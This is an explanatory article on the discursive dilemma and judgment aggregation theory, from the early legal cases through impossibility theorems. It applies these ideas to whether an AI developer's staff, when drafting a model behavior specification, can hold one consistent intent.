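# The discursive dilemma and whether an AI developer's staff can have one consistent intent

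## What is the discursive dilemma?

The discursive dilemma is that a group's majority votes on a set of connected yes-or-no questions can contradict one another, even when each member's own views are consistent. Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with more than one judge. Philosophers and economists then built a general theory around it, called judgment aggregation. The problem is relevant to AI because people often say that an AI model should do what its developer intends, and the developer is usually a company with many staff.

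### Three judges and a contract

The standard example comes from two law professors, Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*. A plaintiff sues a defendant for breach of contract before three judges. Under a simplified version of contract law, the defendant is liable if and only if the parties had a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. All three judges accept that rule. They differ on how it applies:

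| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's row is consistent. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but no breach, and so finds no liability. Judge 2 thinks the conduct would have been a breach but that there was no contract. The bottom row is inconsistent. If the judges vote directly on liability, they find the defendant not liable by two votes to one. If they vote separately on the contract and the breach, they find by two to one on each question that there was a valid contract and that the defendant breached it, so the law makes the defendant liable. No judge has changed their mind or reasoned badly, so the verdict depends entirely on which votes the court counts.

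This can happen because different judges make up the two majorities. Judges 1 and 3 believe there was a contract, Judges 2 and 3 believe there was a breach, and only Judge 3 believes both. A larger court can have the same problem. Among 101 judges, 51 could accept the contract and 51 the breach, while only one accepted both.

A court can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether its judges vote on the legal issues or on the outcome, a problem Kornhauser and Sager called the doctrinal paradox. There is a decent argument for each method. Mongin (2012) explains in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* that a vote on the outcome respects the verdict each judge would have given alone, whereas a vote on the issues supports the court's decision with the same kind of reasons each judge relied on. Kornhauser and Sager thought neither method was always better.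 They wanted judges to face the problem openly when it came up and hold a "metavote" on which method to use.

### How the problem came up in law

An earlier paper by Kornhauser and Sager, *Unpacking the Court* (1986), criticizes theories of adjudication for treating judging as something one person does alone, when appeal judges almost always sit in panels. Near the end, it describes a criminal appeal in which the defendant gives two grounds for reversing his conviction, a coerced confession and a badly selected jury. Either would be enough. Judge A accepts only the complaint about the confession, Judge B accepts only the complaint about the jury, and Judge C accepts neither. If the judges vote ground by ground, each ground loses two to one and the conviction stands, even though two of the three judges believe the trial was defective and would have reversed. Kornhauser and Sager found this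 unfair to the defendant, though they granted that voting by issue might keep the law on confessions, or on juries, more orderly from one case to the next.

Mongin dates the paradox to Kornhauser's solo 1992 article and says that the 1986 paper does not contain it at all. He is right about the name and the definition, but the criminal appeal in the 1986 paper has the same structure, and the paper describes its result as "paradoxical".

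Real cases tend to be messier than the contract example, which is why, according to Mongin, Kornhauser and Sager invented it. One fairly clean real case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co., Inc* (1949). The Constitution lets federal courts hear suits between citizens of different states. In 1940 Congress passed an Act that also let them hear suits between citizens of a state and citizens of the District of Columbia, which is not a state. An insurance company from the District used the Act to sue a Virginia company in a federal trial court in Maryland, which held the Act unconstitutional.

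There were two ways to save it. One was to hold that the District counts as a "State" for this purpose. The other was to hold that Congress could give federal courts this extra work under its separate power to govern the District. The nine Justices divided like this:

| | Does the District count as a "State"? | Can Congress rely on its separate power? | Is the Act valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutledge, Murphy | yes | no | yes |
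| Jackson, Black, Burton | no | yes | yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | no | no | no |
| Court | no (2–7) | no (3–6) | yes (5–4) |

The Act survived by five votes to four, though, as Justia's *Controversies Between Citizens of Different States* puts it, "for widely divergent reasons". A large majority of the Justices rejected each of the two arguments for the Act. Had they voted on the arguments and then drawn the conclusion, they would have struck it down. Either argument would have been enough to uphold the Act, whereas the contract case required both conditions to hold.

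### From courts to groups in general

The political philosopher Philip Pettit extended the paradox beyond the courts in 2001. He and Christian List then gave it its modern form. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) argue that the problem does not require a legal doctrine. It can arise whenever people discuss a matter together and agree that it is connected with other matters, which is why it is called "discursive". A promotions committee, for example, has to decide whether a candidate is qualified, has enough experience and will work well with her colleagues, and whether to promote her. Political parties, churches and corporations bound by their shareholders' policies also have to form linked judgments, as do workers deciding together whether to give up a pay rise for a safety measure.

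The questions can also come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September they must decide whether to cut other spending, and their earlier votes affect what they can sensibly say. If a majority rejects the cuts, all three of the party's positions have majority support, but no budget can fit them unless the party is willing to borrow.

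Mongin is not much impressed by this widening, because he thinks it was already obvious that the paradox occurs outside courts. He thinks the real change is formal. Kornhauser and Sager had described two procedures with different results. List and Pettit instead had the judges vote on the legal rule itself, along with the contract, the breach and the liability, and then looked at everything the court accepts. In the contract case, the court accepts that there was a contract, that there was a breach, that these two together make the defendant liable, and that the defendant is not liable. Those four claims cannot all be true, and one can see this without knowing which are premises and which is the conclusion.

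Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, says that the shift looks trivial but has far-reaching consequences, since theorists can now ask whether voting on any set of connected claims could produce an inconsistent result. He also thinks the shift lost some distinctions that matter in law. Lawyers care which questions are the issues and which is the case, and it is doubtful that judges vote on a legal doctrine in the way they vote on whether there was a breach. A doctrine may be more like a command than a claim that could be true or false.

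The lawyers saw a choice between two ways of counting votes. List and Pettit drew the more general lesson that a group's majority views can be inconsistent even when each member's views are consistent. A group therefore has to choose between following the majority on every question, which risks contradiction, and keeping its views consistent, which may require overruling a majority on some question. That question need not be the conclusion. The court, for example, could keep its verdict of no liability and give up its finding that there was a breach. This general conflict is the discursive dilemma, and theorems proved since 2002 show that it affects many voting rules besides majority rule.

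### The basic terms

A *judgment* is the yes-or-no acceptance of a proposition. List and Pettit distinguish it from a degree of confidence. Someone can judge that a breach is probable, but they can't make that judgment to degree 0.7. A judgment also differs from a preference. Kornhauser and Sager point out that if one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is mistaken. But if one thinks meat is healthier and the other thinks fish is, at least one of them is wrong, and the disagreement gives both a reason to reconsider.

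A group that only has to combine preferences can often ignore the dilemma. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro because she thinks its food is better. Jane thinks the rib restaurant has better food but wants the bistro because it is nearer. Lisa wants the rib restaurant for its food. Two of the three think that quality should decide, and two think that the rib restaurant has the better food, so a vote on reasons would choose the rib restaurant. But two of them want to eat at the bistro, and it would be strange to tell them that they can't. The dilemma matters when a group has to answer for its reasons as well as its choice.

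The remaining terms are easiest to explain using the contract case. Here *v* stands for "there was a valid contract", *b* for "there was a breach" and *l* for "the defendant is liable". ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ↔ means "if and only if". In this notation, the legal rule is *l* ↔ (*v* ∧ *b*).

- The *agenda* is the set of connected propositions, with their negations, on which the group must judge. Here it has eight members: *v*, *b*, *l*, the rule, and the negation of each.
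- A *judgment set* contains all the propositions on the agenda that one person, or the group, accepts. Judge 1's is {*v*, ¬*b*, ¬*l*, *l* ↔ (*v* ∧ *b*)}.
- A *profile* is the list of every member's judgment set, so in this case a list of three.
- An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns each profile into one judgment set for the group. Majority voting on every proposition is one such rule, and always adopting Judge 2's views is another.

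Theorists usually require a judgment set to meet three conditions. It is *consistent* if everything in it can be true at once. It is *complete* if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation. It is *deductively closed* if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows logically from its contents.

All three judges pass all three tests. Majority voting gives the court {*v*, *b*, ¬*l*, *l* ↔ (*v* ∧ *b*)}, which is complete and inconsistent. (List and Pettit's own test of consistency is narrower and only forbids accepting a proposition together with its negation. By that test the court's set fails on deductive closure instead, because *v*, *b* and the rule entail *l*, and the court does not accept *l*. The trouble is the same.)

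Kornhauser and Sager recognized that judges who each have a coherent view of the law can still produce an incoherent body of decisions. Their 1986 claim that a court will decide consistently if each of its judges does can seem to deny this, but they meant that the court will decide the same kind of case in the same way each time it comes up. That is true as long as the judges stick to their views, but it doesn't guarantee that the court's answers to different questions fit together.

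### How it differs from Condorcet's cycle

The discursive dilemma may remind some readers of an older paradox in voting theory. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that majority preferences can form a cycle. Kornhauser and Sager give an example in which three judges rank three possible rationales for a decision. One judge ranks A above C above B, another ranks B above A above C, and the last ranks C above B above A. Two of the three then prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C, so whichever rationale the court picks, a majority would prefer another.

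In that story the voters rank options and the group cannot find a best one, whereas in the contract case nobody ranks anything. A clear majority gives a clear answer to each question, but the answers conflict when taken together. Kornhauser and Sager thought rankings were the wrong model for courts in any case, since a court has to give an answer but does not need to rank all the possible answers.

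The two problems are still related. Mongin points out that Condorcet treated a preference as a proposition that a voter accepts or rejects, such as "A is preferable to B", and described the majority's choices as an "inconsistent system". On that reading, the cycle is one case of the wider problem, in which the connected propositions are about which options are better than others.

### What a developer intends

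A *behavior specification* is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. It typically sets out general principles and guidance on particular sorts of request, and the guidance ought to follow from the principles. So the people who decide its contents, much like the judges, need consistent answers to a set of connected questions.

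When a specification doesn't cover a case or is unclear, it is natural to ask what the developer intended. If one person had written the specification, the question would be what that person intended. But a developer is a company, and its researchers, lawyers, policy staff and executives may each have a clear and consistent view of how the model should behave and still disagree with one another. Saying what "the developer" intends therefore requires an aggregation rule, which is a method for combining their separate judgments into a single set.

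## How could it arise when staff decide how an AI model should behave?

Suppose three reviewers at an AI company have to decide whether its model should tell people the dosage limits of prescription drugs, meaning how much of a drug a patient can safely take. The example is invented. The reviewers consider three propositions:

- *P*: the information is easy to find elsewhere.
- *Q*: most people who ask have a legitimate reason.
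- *R*: the model should answer.

All three agree that the model should answer if and only if both conditions hold, or *R* ↔ (*P* ∧ *Q*). Their views are as follows:

| | *P*: easy to find? | *Q*: mostly legitimate? | *R*: should the model answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Reviewer 2 thinks anyone can read the dose limits on a package leaflet, but that too many people who ask a chatbot for them intend to misuse the drug. Reviewer 3 trusts the people who ask, but thinks a reliable figure is hard to find because a safe limit depends on a patient's age, weight and other medicines. Both want the model to refuse, but each rejects the other's reason.

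If the company asks the reviewers only about *R*, they vote two to one against answering, and the model refuses. If it asks them about *P* and *Q* and then applies the rule they share, the model answers. If it asks about *P*, *Q*, *R* and the rule, and writes down each majority view, its guidance will state that the information is easy to find, that most people who ask have a good reason, that the model should answer whenever both are true, and that the model should not answer.

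The contradiction can arise even if the reviewers disagree about the rule. Suppose Reviewer 1 still accepted *P* and *Q* but rejected the rule because she thought a model should always leave dosage to pharmacists. All three reviewers would then want the model to refuse, even though majorities would still accept *P*, *Q* and the rule.

### Why behavior specifications invite the problem

A specification contains several kinds of statement that depend on one another. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a mix of high-level principles, rubrics for gray areas, and short example exchanges that usually pair a compliant reply with a violating one. OpenAI compares this mix to a written constitution and the case law that applies it. A principle does resemble a legal doctrine, and an example resembles a verdict. Staff can disagree about the principle, about whether it covers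 a particular case, or about the verdict.

One of OpenAI's published examples concerns a user who wants help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply gets on with the plan, and the violating reply begins by asking the user to think about the ethics of the business. Here is an invented disagreement about a case like that:

| | Rule: the model should not lecture people about lawful plans | Application: opening with ethical questions would be a lecture | Verdict: the model should not open with them |
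|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | yes | no | no |
| Safety researcher | no | yes | no |
| Product manager | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The lawyer accepts the rule but thinks the ethical questions are ordinary business advice, because people often sue tobacco companies. The safety researcher considers the questions a lecture but thinks one is appropriate when a lawful product kills many of its customers.

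In this table, the rule and the application together entail the verdict, but someone who rejects one of them could still favor the verdict for another reason, such as keeping replies short. This makes a contradiction a little harder to produce than in the dosage case, because the two dissenters must each reject the verdict as well as the rule or the application.

A company could easily miss the problem if it consulted staff on each statement separately. Staff might settle the rule in one meeting, sort cases under it in another, and choose the example replies in a third. A model that reasoned from the rule would write the tobacco plan straight away, while a model that imitated the example would start with ethics. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a separate set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. If a company built such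 a test from the example, a model that obeyed the rule could fail it.

OpenAI tries to make its rules consistent with one another and with the behavior it intends, so an editor who saw these three statements together would presumably object. But the editor couldn't tell from the conflict alone which majority to overrule.

In a disagreement like the tobacco one, the contradiction can appear only if staff are split on the verdict, because a majority for the rule and a majority for the application must share at least one member, who has to accept the verdict too. Hard cases are therefore the most likely to cause it. OpenAI says that its examples often use a hard prompt near an important decision boundary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the October 2026 revision with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), and complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined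 answers" and so teach little about difficult cases. If he is right, those examples are also unlikely to cause the contradiction, since people who disagree about the principle would still agree about the reply.

### Decisions made months apart

The connected questions need not come up together, as List and Pettit's example of a political party shows. Suppose that the party's members rule out borrowing, and that the budget has room for a tax cut or for more defense spending, but not for both unless other spending falls. Three wings of equal size could then vote like this:

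| | January: cut taxes? | June: raise defense spending? | September: cut other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wing | yes | no | no |
| Second wing | no | yes | no |
| Third wing | yes | yes | yes |
| Party | yes | yes | no |

The party's budget doesn't add up, even though each wing's does. Nobody could have spotted a mistake in January or June, because there wasn't one yet.

If the party stands by its earlier votes, the order of the meetings decides the outcome, because the last question has to be settled against the wishes of most members. In the order above, the party has to cut other spending even though two of its three wings oppose the cut. If it had voted on other spending in June and on defense in September, it would have kept other spending and given up the defense increase, which two of the three wings want.

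Developers also write their specifications in stages. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published guidelines, notes that OpenAI released its Model Spec in May 2024 and updated it in February and April 2025. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the version of August 18, 2026, added clarifications about teenagers and a section on what the model can and cannot do. The version of October 29 added guidance on context and on supporting human oversight, removed most of the detailed advice on style, and reorganized the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists "faithfulness to human intent" as one of them.

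This shows that OpenAI returned to related questions at different times, quite possibly with different people taking part, though it isn't evidence that the Model Spec contains a contradiction like the party's. The dosage reviewers could settle *P* in one revision and *Q* in the next, and discover only in a third that most of them want the model to refuse. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages in October, often piecemeal. He thought most of the line edits were improvements, but someone who improves one passage may not reread every other passage that depends on it.

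### How often would the views clash?

The political theorist Christian List calculated how likely a group is to contradict itself in this way. His paper *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002) treats each person's set of judgments as a random draw. A reviewer with consistent views on the dosage question can accept both premises, only *P*, only *Q*, or neither. Suppose these four options are equally likely and the reviewers decide independently.

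Three reviewers then have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely profiles. The majority views contradict one another only if one reviewer accepts both premises, one accepts only *P*, and one accepts only *Q*. There are six ways to assign these positions to the reviewers, so the probability is 6 in 64, or about 9%.

In a very large group, the probability of a dilemma approaches one quarter. *P* and *Q* each get a majority half the time, so both do about a quarter of the time. Only around a quarter of the members accept both premises, so a majority almost certainly rejects *R*.

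Because a specification covers many topics, the chance of a contradiction somewhere in it can be much higher than nine percent. If three reviewers decided twenty unrelated questions of this form under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one contradiction would be about 86%.

There is no good reason to think that the four positions are equally likely, and the answer changes a great deal if they are not. These are some of List's figures, rounded, for the probability of a contradiction in groups of different sizes:

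| Chance of accepting both / only *P* / only *Q* / neither | 3 people | 11 people | 31 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20% | 11% | 32% | 50% | 71% | over 99% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5% | 13% | 30% | 28% | 16% | under 1% |
| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1% | 22% | 62% | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |

List proves more generally that a contradiction becomes almost certain as the group grows if each person has a more than 50% chance of accepting *P*, a more than 50% chance of accepting *Q*, and a less than 50% chance of accepting both. If any of these three inequalities is reversed, the probability falls towards zero. A tiny change in opinion can therefore make a contradiction very unlikely instead of almost certain in a very large group, but the effect is smaller in groups of ordinary size. For example, when 20% accept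 only *P* and 20% accept only *Q*, raising the share who accept both from 49% to 51% lowers the probability of a contradiction among 101 people from 58% to 42%.

The dilemma becomes more likely as conditions are added. Suppose the model should answer only if four independent conditions hold, and 80% of a large staff accept each one. Only about 41% accept all four, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41. The staff would approve every condition by four to one and still reject the conclusion. For a large group to avoid this with *k* independent conditions, each condition needs support above the *k*th root of one half, which is about 71% for two conditions, 84% for four and 93% for ten. The same arithmetic applies to a specification that treats any one of several grounds as enough to refuse, because the model then answers only if every ground is absent.

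List also considers questions that have a right answer. Suppose *P* and *Q* are both true and each reviewer has a 60% chance of judging each correctly. A large group will almost certainly vote correctly on *P* and on *Q*, but only 36% of its members will accept both, so most will be wrong about *R*. Adding more reviewers of this quality makes the contradiction more likely. If *P* or *Q* is false, the same reviewers will probably vote it down, and the contradiction will not arise. List finds that Condorcet's cycles, by contrast, tend to disappear in large groups when the members are slightly better than chance at picking the right option.

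These calculations assume that a reviewer's view of *P* is independent of their view of *Q*. In practice, someone who is relaxed about one risk is often relaxed about another. List points out that a strong link between the two views greatly reduces the chance of a contradiction, and that if everyone accepts both premises or neither, no contradiction can occur.

Views can also be linked in the opposite direction. Suppose 72% of a large staff accept *P* and 72% accept *Q*. If the two judgments are independent, about 52% accept both, and the staff's majority views are consistent. But if nobody who rejects *P* also rejects *Q*, only 44% accept both, and the majority views contradict one another. A company might end up like this if each department had one worry of its own and deferred to colleagues on everything else. The effect is limited because two majorities of the same staff must overlap,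 so some people will always accept both premises.

Colleagues also influence one another. The dilemma does not arise if this leads most of them to the same complete set of judgments, but if they mostly follow their own department's line, having more staff does little to prevent it. If three departments of equal size held the views of the three dosage reviewers, the majority judgments would contradict one another whether there were 3 staff or 3,000.

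*The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes* (Liu and Xia, 2022) extends List's results to cover some of this. Its model lets people's underlying leanings be related in any way and adds independent noise to each person's vote. It also allows any number of premises, any logical connection between premises and conclusion, and voting thresholds other than a simple majority. Under mild assumptions, Liu and Xia show that the worst-case probability of a contradiction is zero, shrinks exponentially as the group grows, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or does not approach zero. The best case has the same four possibilities. In one of their examples with two premises, each person is either equally likely to take any of the four positions, or has a 4% chance of accepting neither premise and a 32% chance of taking each other position. Even with the mix of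 these two types that makes a contradiction least likely, its probability does not approach zero as the group grows.

All of this is theory, and Liu and Xia say that nobody knows how often the paradox occurs in practice, because courts and the other obvious places to look decide few cases and keep their deliberations private. AI companies are not much easier to study. The published version of List's paper, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), suggests that the paradox is likely "under plausible conditions", but a company's staff may not meet those conditions.

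List gives some suggestive evidence from an ordinary election. In 1990, Californians voted on three related environmental propositions, accepting two and rejecting one. A study of a sample of voters found that fewer than 6% had voted for that combination. Nobody asked the voters to approve the package as a whole, so the results were not contradictory. If someone had asked, the voters would presumably have rejected the package, contradicting their decisions on the separate propositions.

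### What if nobody votes?

Staff at an AI company may talk questions through instead of voting. If they come to agree on every question, there are no differing views to combine and the dilemma doesn't arise. OpenAI reports that "real consensus is often possible", especially once people write down the tradeoffs precisely. But when staff don't reach consensus, the company still has to deal with the disagreement somehow.

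An editor might circulate draft guidance on dosage limits and get three threads of comments, about *P*, *Q* and *R*. If she closes each thread in line with what most commenters seem to think, the guidance could contain the same contradiction as the bottom row of the dosage table, even though nobody has voted. The same could happen if a manager gauged opinion in a meeting, or dropped whichever sentences met the most resistance. If the company's position on each point follows the balance of opinion on that point, the company can contradict itself with or without a ballot. If an executive decided everything alone, the staff's disagreements would have no such effect.

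List and Pettit had already allowed for discussion. In their workplace example, three employees will each give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so every condition has a two-to-one majority, but all three employees reject the sacrifice. List and Pettit specify that the employees hold these views "after appropriate dialogue and deliberation". Because they stipulate this, the example shows that the problem can survive a good discussion, but not how often it would.

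Discussion that stops too early can increase the risk. Suppose that half of a large staff accept *P* and half accept *Q*, independently, which gives the one-in-four chance of a contradiction worked out above. If discussion raises support for each premise to 60%, only 36% accept both, and a contradiction is almost certain. If further discussion raises support to 80%, then 64% accept both, and a contradiction is unlikely.

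A company may also never find out that it has the problem. List notes that many common procedures conceal the paradox even when people's views have the pattern that produces it. If a team of three discusses only whether the model should state dosage limits, it will settle on refusing, without learning that each of the two conditions for answering has majority support. If the same three people discuss only the two conditions, they will settle on answering, without learning that most of them are against it. In either case, they would think they had reached a sensible decision.

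## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Majority voting is only one aggregation rule, and a company that ran into the discursive dilemma might hope to escape it by choosing another. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that a large family of alternatives fail too. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people whose agenda includes two unconnected propositions, *P* and *Q*, along with "both *P* and *Q*" and the negations of all three. It concerns aggregation rules that meet three conditions:

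- *Universal domain.* The rule must work for every possible profile in which each member's judgment set is complete, consistent and deductively closed. It can't rely on members happening to agree, or on their disagreeing in a convenient pattern.
- *Anonymity.* The rule must give every member's judgments the same weight. If two members swapped judgment sets, the group's judgment set would stay the same.
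- *Systematicity.* The group's judgment on a proposition must depend only on which members accept that proposition, and it must depend on them in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group must accept both or neither.

No aggregation rule that meets all three conditions gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment set for every profile.

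List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable" and find anonymity compelling, but they admit that systematicity, which combines independence and neutrality, is more controversial. Independence requires the group to settle each proposition using only members' judgments on that proposition. Neutrality requires the group to hold every proposition to the same standard, so that accepting *P* takes the same support as accepting ¬*P*.

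Independence matters most for the later theorems. In its favor, Mongin points out that it stops whoever sets the agenda from changing the group's judgment on one proposition by adding or removing others. Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, add that the group needs less information from its members and that the order in which it considers the propositions makes no difference. The obvious objection is that the propositions are connected. Someone deciding alone whether a model should answer a question would think about the reasons for answering, but independence requires a group to decide without considering what its members think of those reasons.

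### The proof

Suppose an aggregation rule satisfies anonymity and systematicity. Anonymity means that only the number of members who accept a proposition matters, not which members they are. Systematicity means that a given number of supporters has the same effect on every proposition. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the rule must therefore accept both or reject both. A single profile of individual judgments in which it can do neither is enough to refute the rule.

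Suppose a group has an even number of members, and half accept both *P* and *Q* while the other half accept neither. *P* and ¬*P* then have equal support, so the group contradicts itself if it accepts both, and its judgment set is incomplete if it accepts neither.

If the group has an odd number of members, *n*, which is at least three, let their views divide like this:

- (*n* − 1)/2 members accept both *P* and *Q*.
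- One member accepts only *P*.
- One member accepts only *Q*.
- The remaining (*n* − 3)/2 members accept neither.

*P* has (*n* − 1)/2 + 1 = (*n* + 1)/2 supporters, and so does *Q*. Everyone except the members who accept both propositions accepts "not both", which makes *n* − (*n* − 1)/2 = (*n* + 1)/2 supporters again. With five members, the profile looks like this:

| | *P* | *Q* | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|
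| Member 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Member 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Member 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Member 5 | no | no | yes |
| Supporters | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The group has to accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it holds that *P* is true, that *Q* is true, and that they are not both true. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their negations, so it holds that *P* and *Q* are each false and that both are true. It contradicts itself either way, which completes the proof.

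The theorem isn't limited to tied votes, since it also covers odd groups, which can't tie on any of these propositions. Nor is the argument limited to majority voting. If the five members required two-thirds support, they would accept neither *P*, which has three supporters, nor ¬*P*, which has two. If they adopted the minority view on each proposition, they would accept ¬*P*, ¬*Q* and "both".

The theorem shows that every rule of this kind fails for at least one profile. It doesn't show that a rule fails for most profiles, or that any particular staff's views lead to a contradiction. If all five members accepted *P* and *Q*, for example, majority voting would work. The theorem also doesn't show how often a staff's views would make a rule fail, which depends on the probabilities in List's calculations.

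The theorem also assumes that every member is fully consistent, which few people are. List and Pettit point out that this makes their result stronger, because a rule that fails for some profile of consistent members still fails if inconsistent members are allowed too.

List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, notes that the theorem also holds if the agenda contains "*P* or *Q*" or "if *P* then *Q*" instead of "*P* and *Q*". It applies to the dosage reviewers too. They all agree that the model should answer (*R*) if and only if *P* and *Q* are both true, so the same proof works with *R* in place of "*P* and *Q*".

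### When is majority voting safe?

Some agendas cause no trouble, and we can identify them by their *minimally inconsistent* sets. The members of such a set can't all be true, but removing any one of them leaves a consistent set. For example, {*P*, ¬*P*} is minimally inconsistent, and so is {*P*, *Q*, ¬*R*} for the dosage reviewers.

Majority voting can produce a contradiction if and only if the agenda has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. The argument is short, at least when the number of voters is odd and ties can't occur.

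If no minimally inconsistent set has more than two members, and each person's judgments are consistent, then the majority judgments are consistent too. Otherwise they would include an inconsistent pair. But any two majorities of the same group share at least one person, and that person would have to accept both members of that pair and so be inconsistent.

If the agenda has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, we can choose three of them and divide the group into three parts of nearly equal size. Each part rejects a different one of the three and accepts everything else in the set. Each part's position is consistent, because removing any proposition from a minimally inconsistent set leaves the rest consistent. Fewer than half the group's members reject any given proposition, so each proposition in the set has majority support. The contract case has this form, with one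 judge in each part.

Some questions in writing a behavior specification pass the test. For example, staff might have to decide whether a model may state dosage limits to anyone, to adults, and to doctors. If it may tell anyone, it may tell adults, and if it may tell adults, it may tell doctors. Every minimally inconsistent set here is a pair, such as "it may tell anyone" and "it may not tell doctors", so staff can put all three questions to a majority vote without risking an inconsistent result. That risk arises when two or more judgments together settle another, as the two conditions do in the earlier dosage example.

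### What if some people have more say?

Anonymity is a strong requirement for a company, where a chief executive or a head of safety may well have more say than a new recruit. The most extreme way to drop it is a *dictatorship*, in which the group's judgment set is always that of one fixed member. A dictatorship satisfies universal domain and systematicity, and its results are consistent as long as the dictator's judgments are.

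Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006, according to List, that for the agendas in the 2002 theorem, any rule that satisfies universal domain and systematicity and always gives complete and consistent results is a dictatorship. Unequal voting short of dictatorship, such as giving the head of safety three votes instead of one, therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, extended this result to a much wider class of agendas. The agenda must have a minimally inconsistent set with at least three members, and a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates an even number of its members. The set {*P*, *Q*, ¬*R*} meets both requirements, since negating *P* and *Q* gives {¬*P*, ¬*Q*, ¬*R*}, which is consistent.

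Dietrich and List found that on such agendas, systematicity leaves only dictatorships and *inverse dictatorships*, in which the group always accepts the opposite of what one member thinks. If the group must also respect unanimity, meaning that it must accept any proposition that every member accepts, only dictatorships remain.

The even-number requirement excludes very few agendas. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, show that it excludes only those whose connections can be expressed using just "not" and "if and only if". An example is the agenda containing *P*, *Q*, "*P* if and only if *Q*", and their negations. A group with an odd number of members can judge this agenda consistently by accepting a proposition whenever an odd number of members accept it. Each consistent member accepts either one or all three of the unnegated propositions, so an odd group casts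 an odd number of yes votes on them in total. The group therefore also accepts one or all three, which is consistent.

The rule that escapes the impossibility result is a poor way to decide anything, because one more supporter can make the group reject a proposition. Dokow and Holzman call this escape "narrow and unattractive". *Monotonicity*, the requirement that extra support never counts against a proposition, rules it out.

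### What if some propositions need more support?

Neutrality is also a strong demand. A company might reasonably want more support for judging that its model should answer a dangerous question than for judging that it should refuse. If the group drops neutrality but keeps independence and respects unanimity, whether it can avoid a dictatorship depends on how tightly the propositions on its agenda are connected.

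A proposition *X* on the agenda *conditionally entails* another, *Y*, if some minimally inconsistent set contains both *X* and ¬*Y*. The other members of the set are the condition. Since {*P*, *Q*, ¬*R*} is minimally inconsistent, *P* conditionally entails *R* given *Q*, and ¬*Q* given ¬*R*.

An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other. Nehring and Puppe introduced the idea and call such agendas "totally blocked".

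The table gives the main results. All of them assume universal domain and complete, consistent group judgments. For groups of three or more, an agenda that lacks the property stated in each result allows at least one other kind of rule.

| Property of the agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally inconsistent set of three or more; even-number requirement | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships | Dietrich and List |
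| Minimally inconsistent set of three or more | Systematicity, monotonicity | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |
| Path-connected; even-number requirement | Independence, respect for unanimity | Dictatorships | Dokow and Holzman |
| Path-connected | Independence, respect for unanimity, monotonicity | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |

Nehring and Puppe warn that even when an agenda isn't path-connected, the rules that remain possible can be "almost dictatorial". For instance, a rule might let one person decide some of the questions and another person decide the rest.

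*Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) generalizes Dokow and Holzman's theorem to rules that need not respect unanimity. It also provides a version of the main proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

### Two versions of the dosage agenda

The dosage example shows how much can depend on the agenda. Suppose that the company has already fixed the link between the reasons and the answer, so that *R* is true if and only if *P* and *Q* both are. The reviewers judge only *P*, *Q*, *R* and their negations. Apart from trivial pairs such as {*P*, ¬*P*}, the minimally inconsistent sets are:

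- {*R*, ¬*P*}
- {*R*, ¬*Q*}
- {*P*, *Q*, ¬*R*}

Dokow and Holzman use this agenda as an example and find ten conditional entailments. Four start from a negated proposition. ¬*P* and ¬*Q* each entail ¬*R*, and ¬*R* entails ¬*P* given *Q* and ¬*Q* given *P*. All four lead to another negated proposition, so a chain that reaches a negation can never get back to *P*, *Q* or *R*. The agenda therefore isn't path-connected, and some rule other than dictatorship must satisfy the theorem's conditions.

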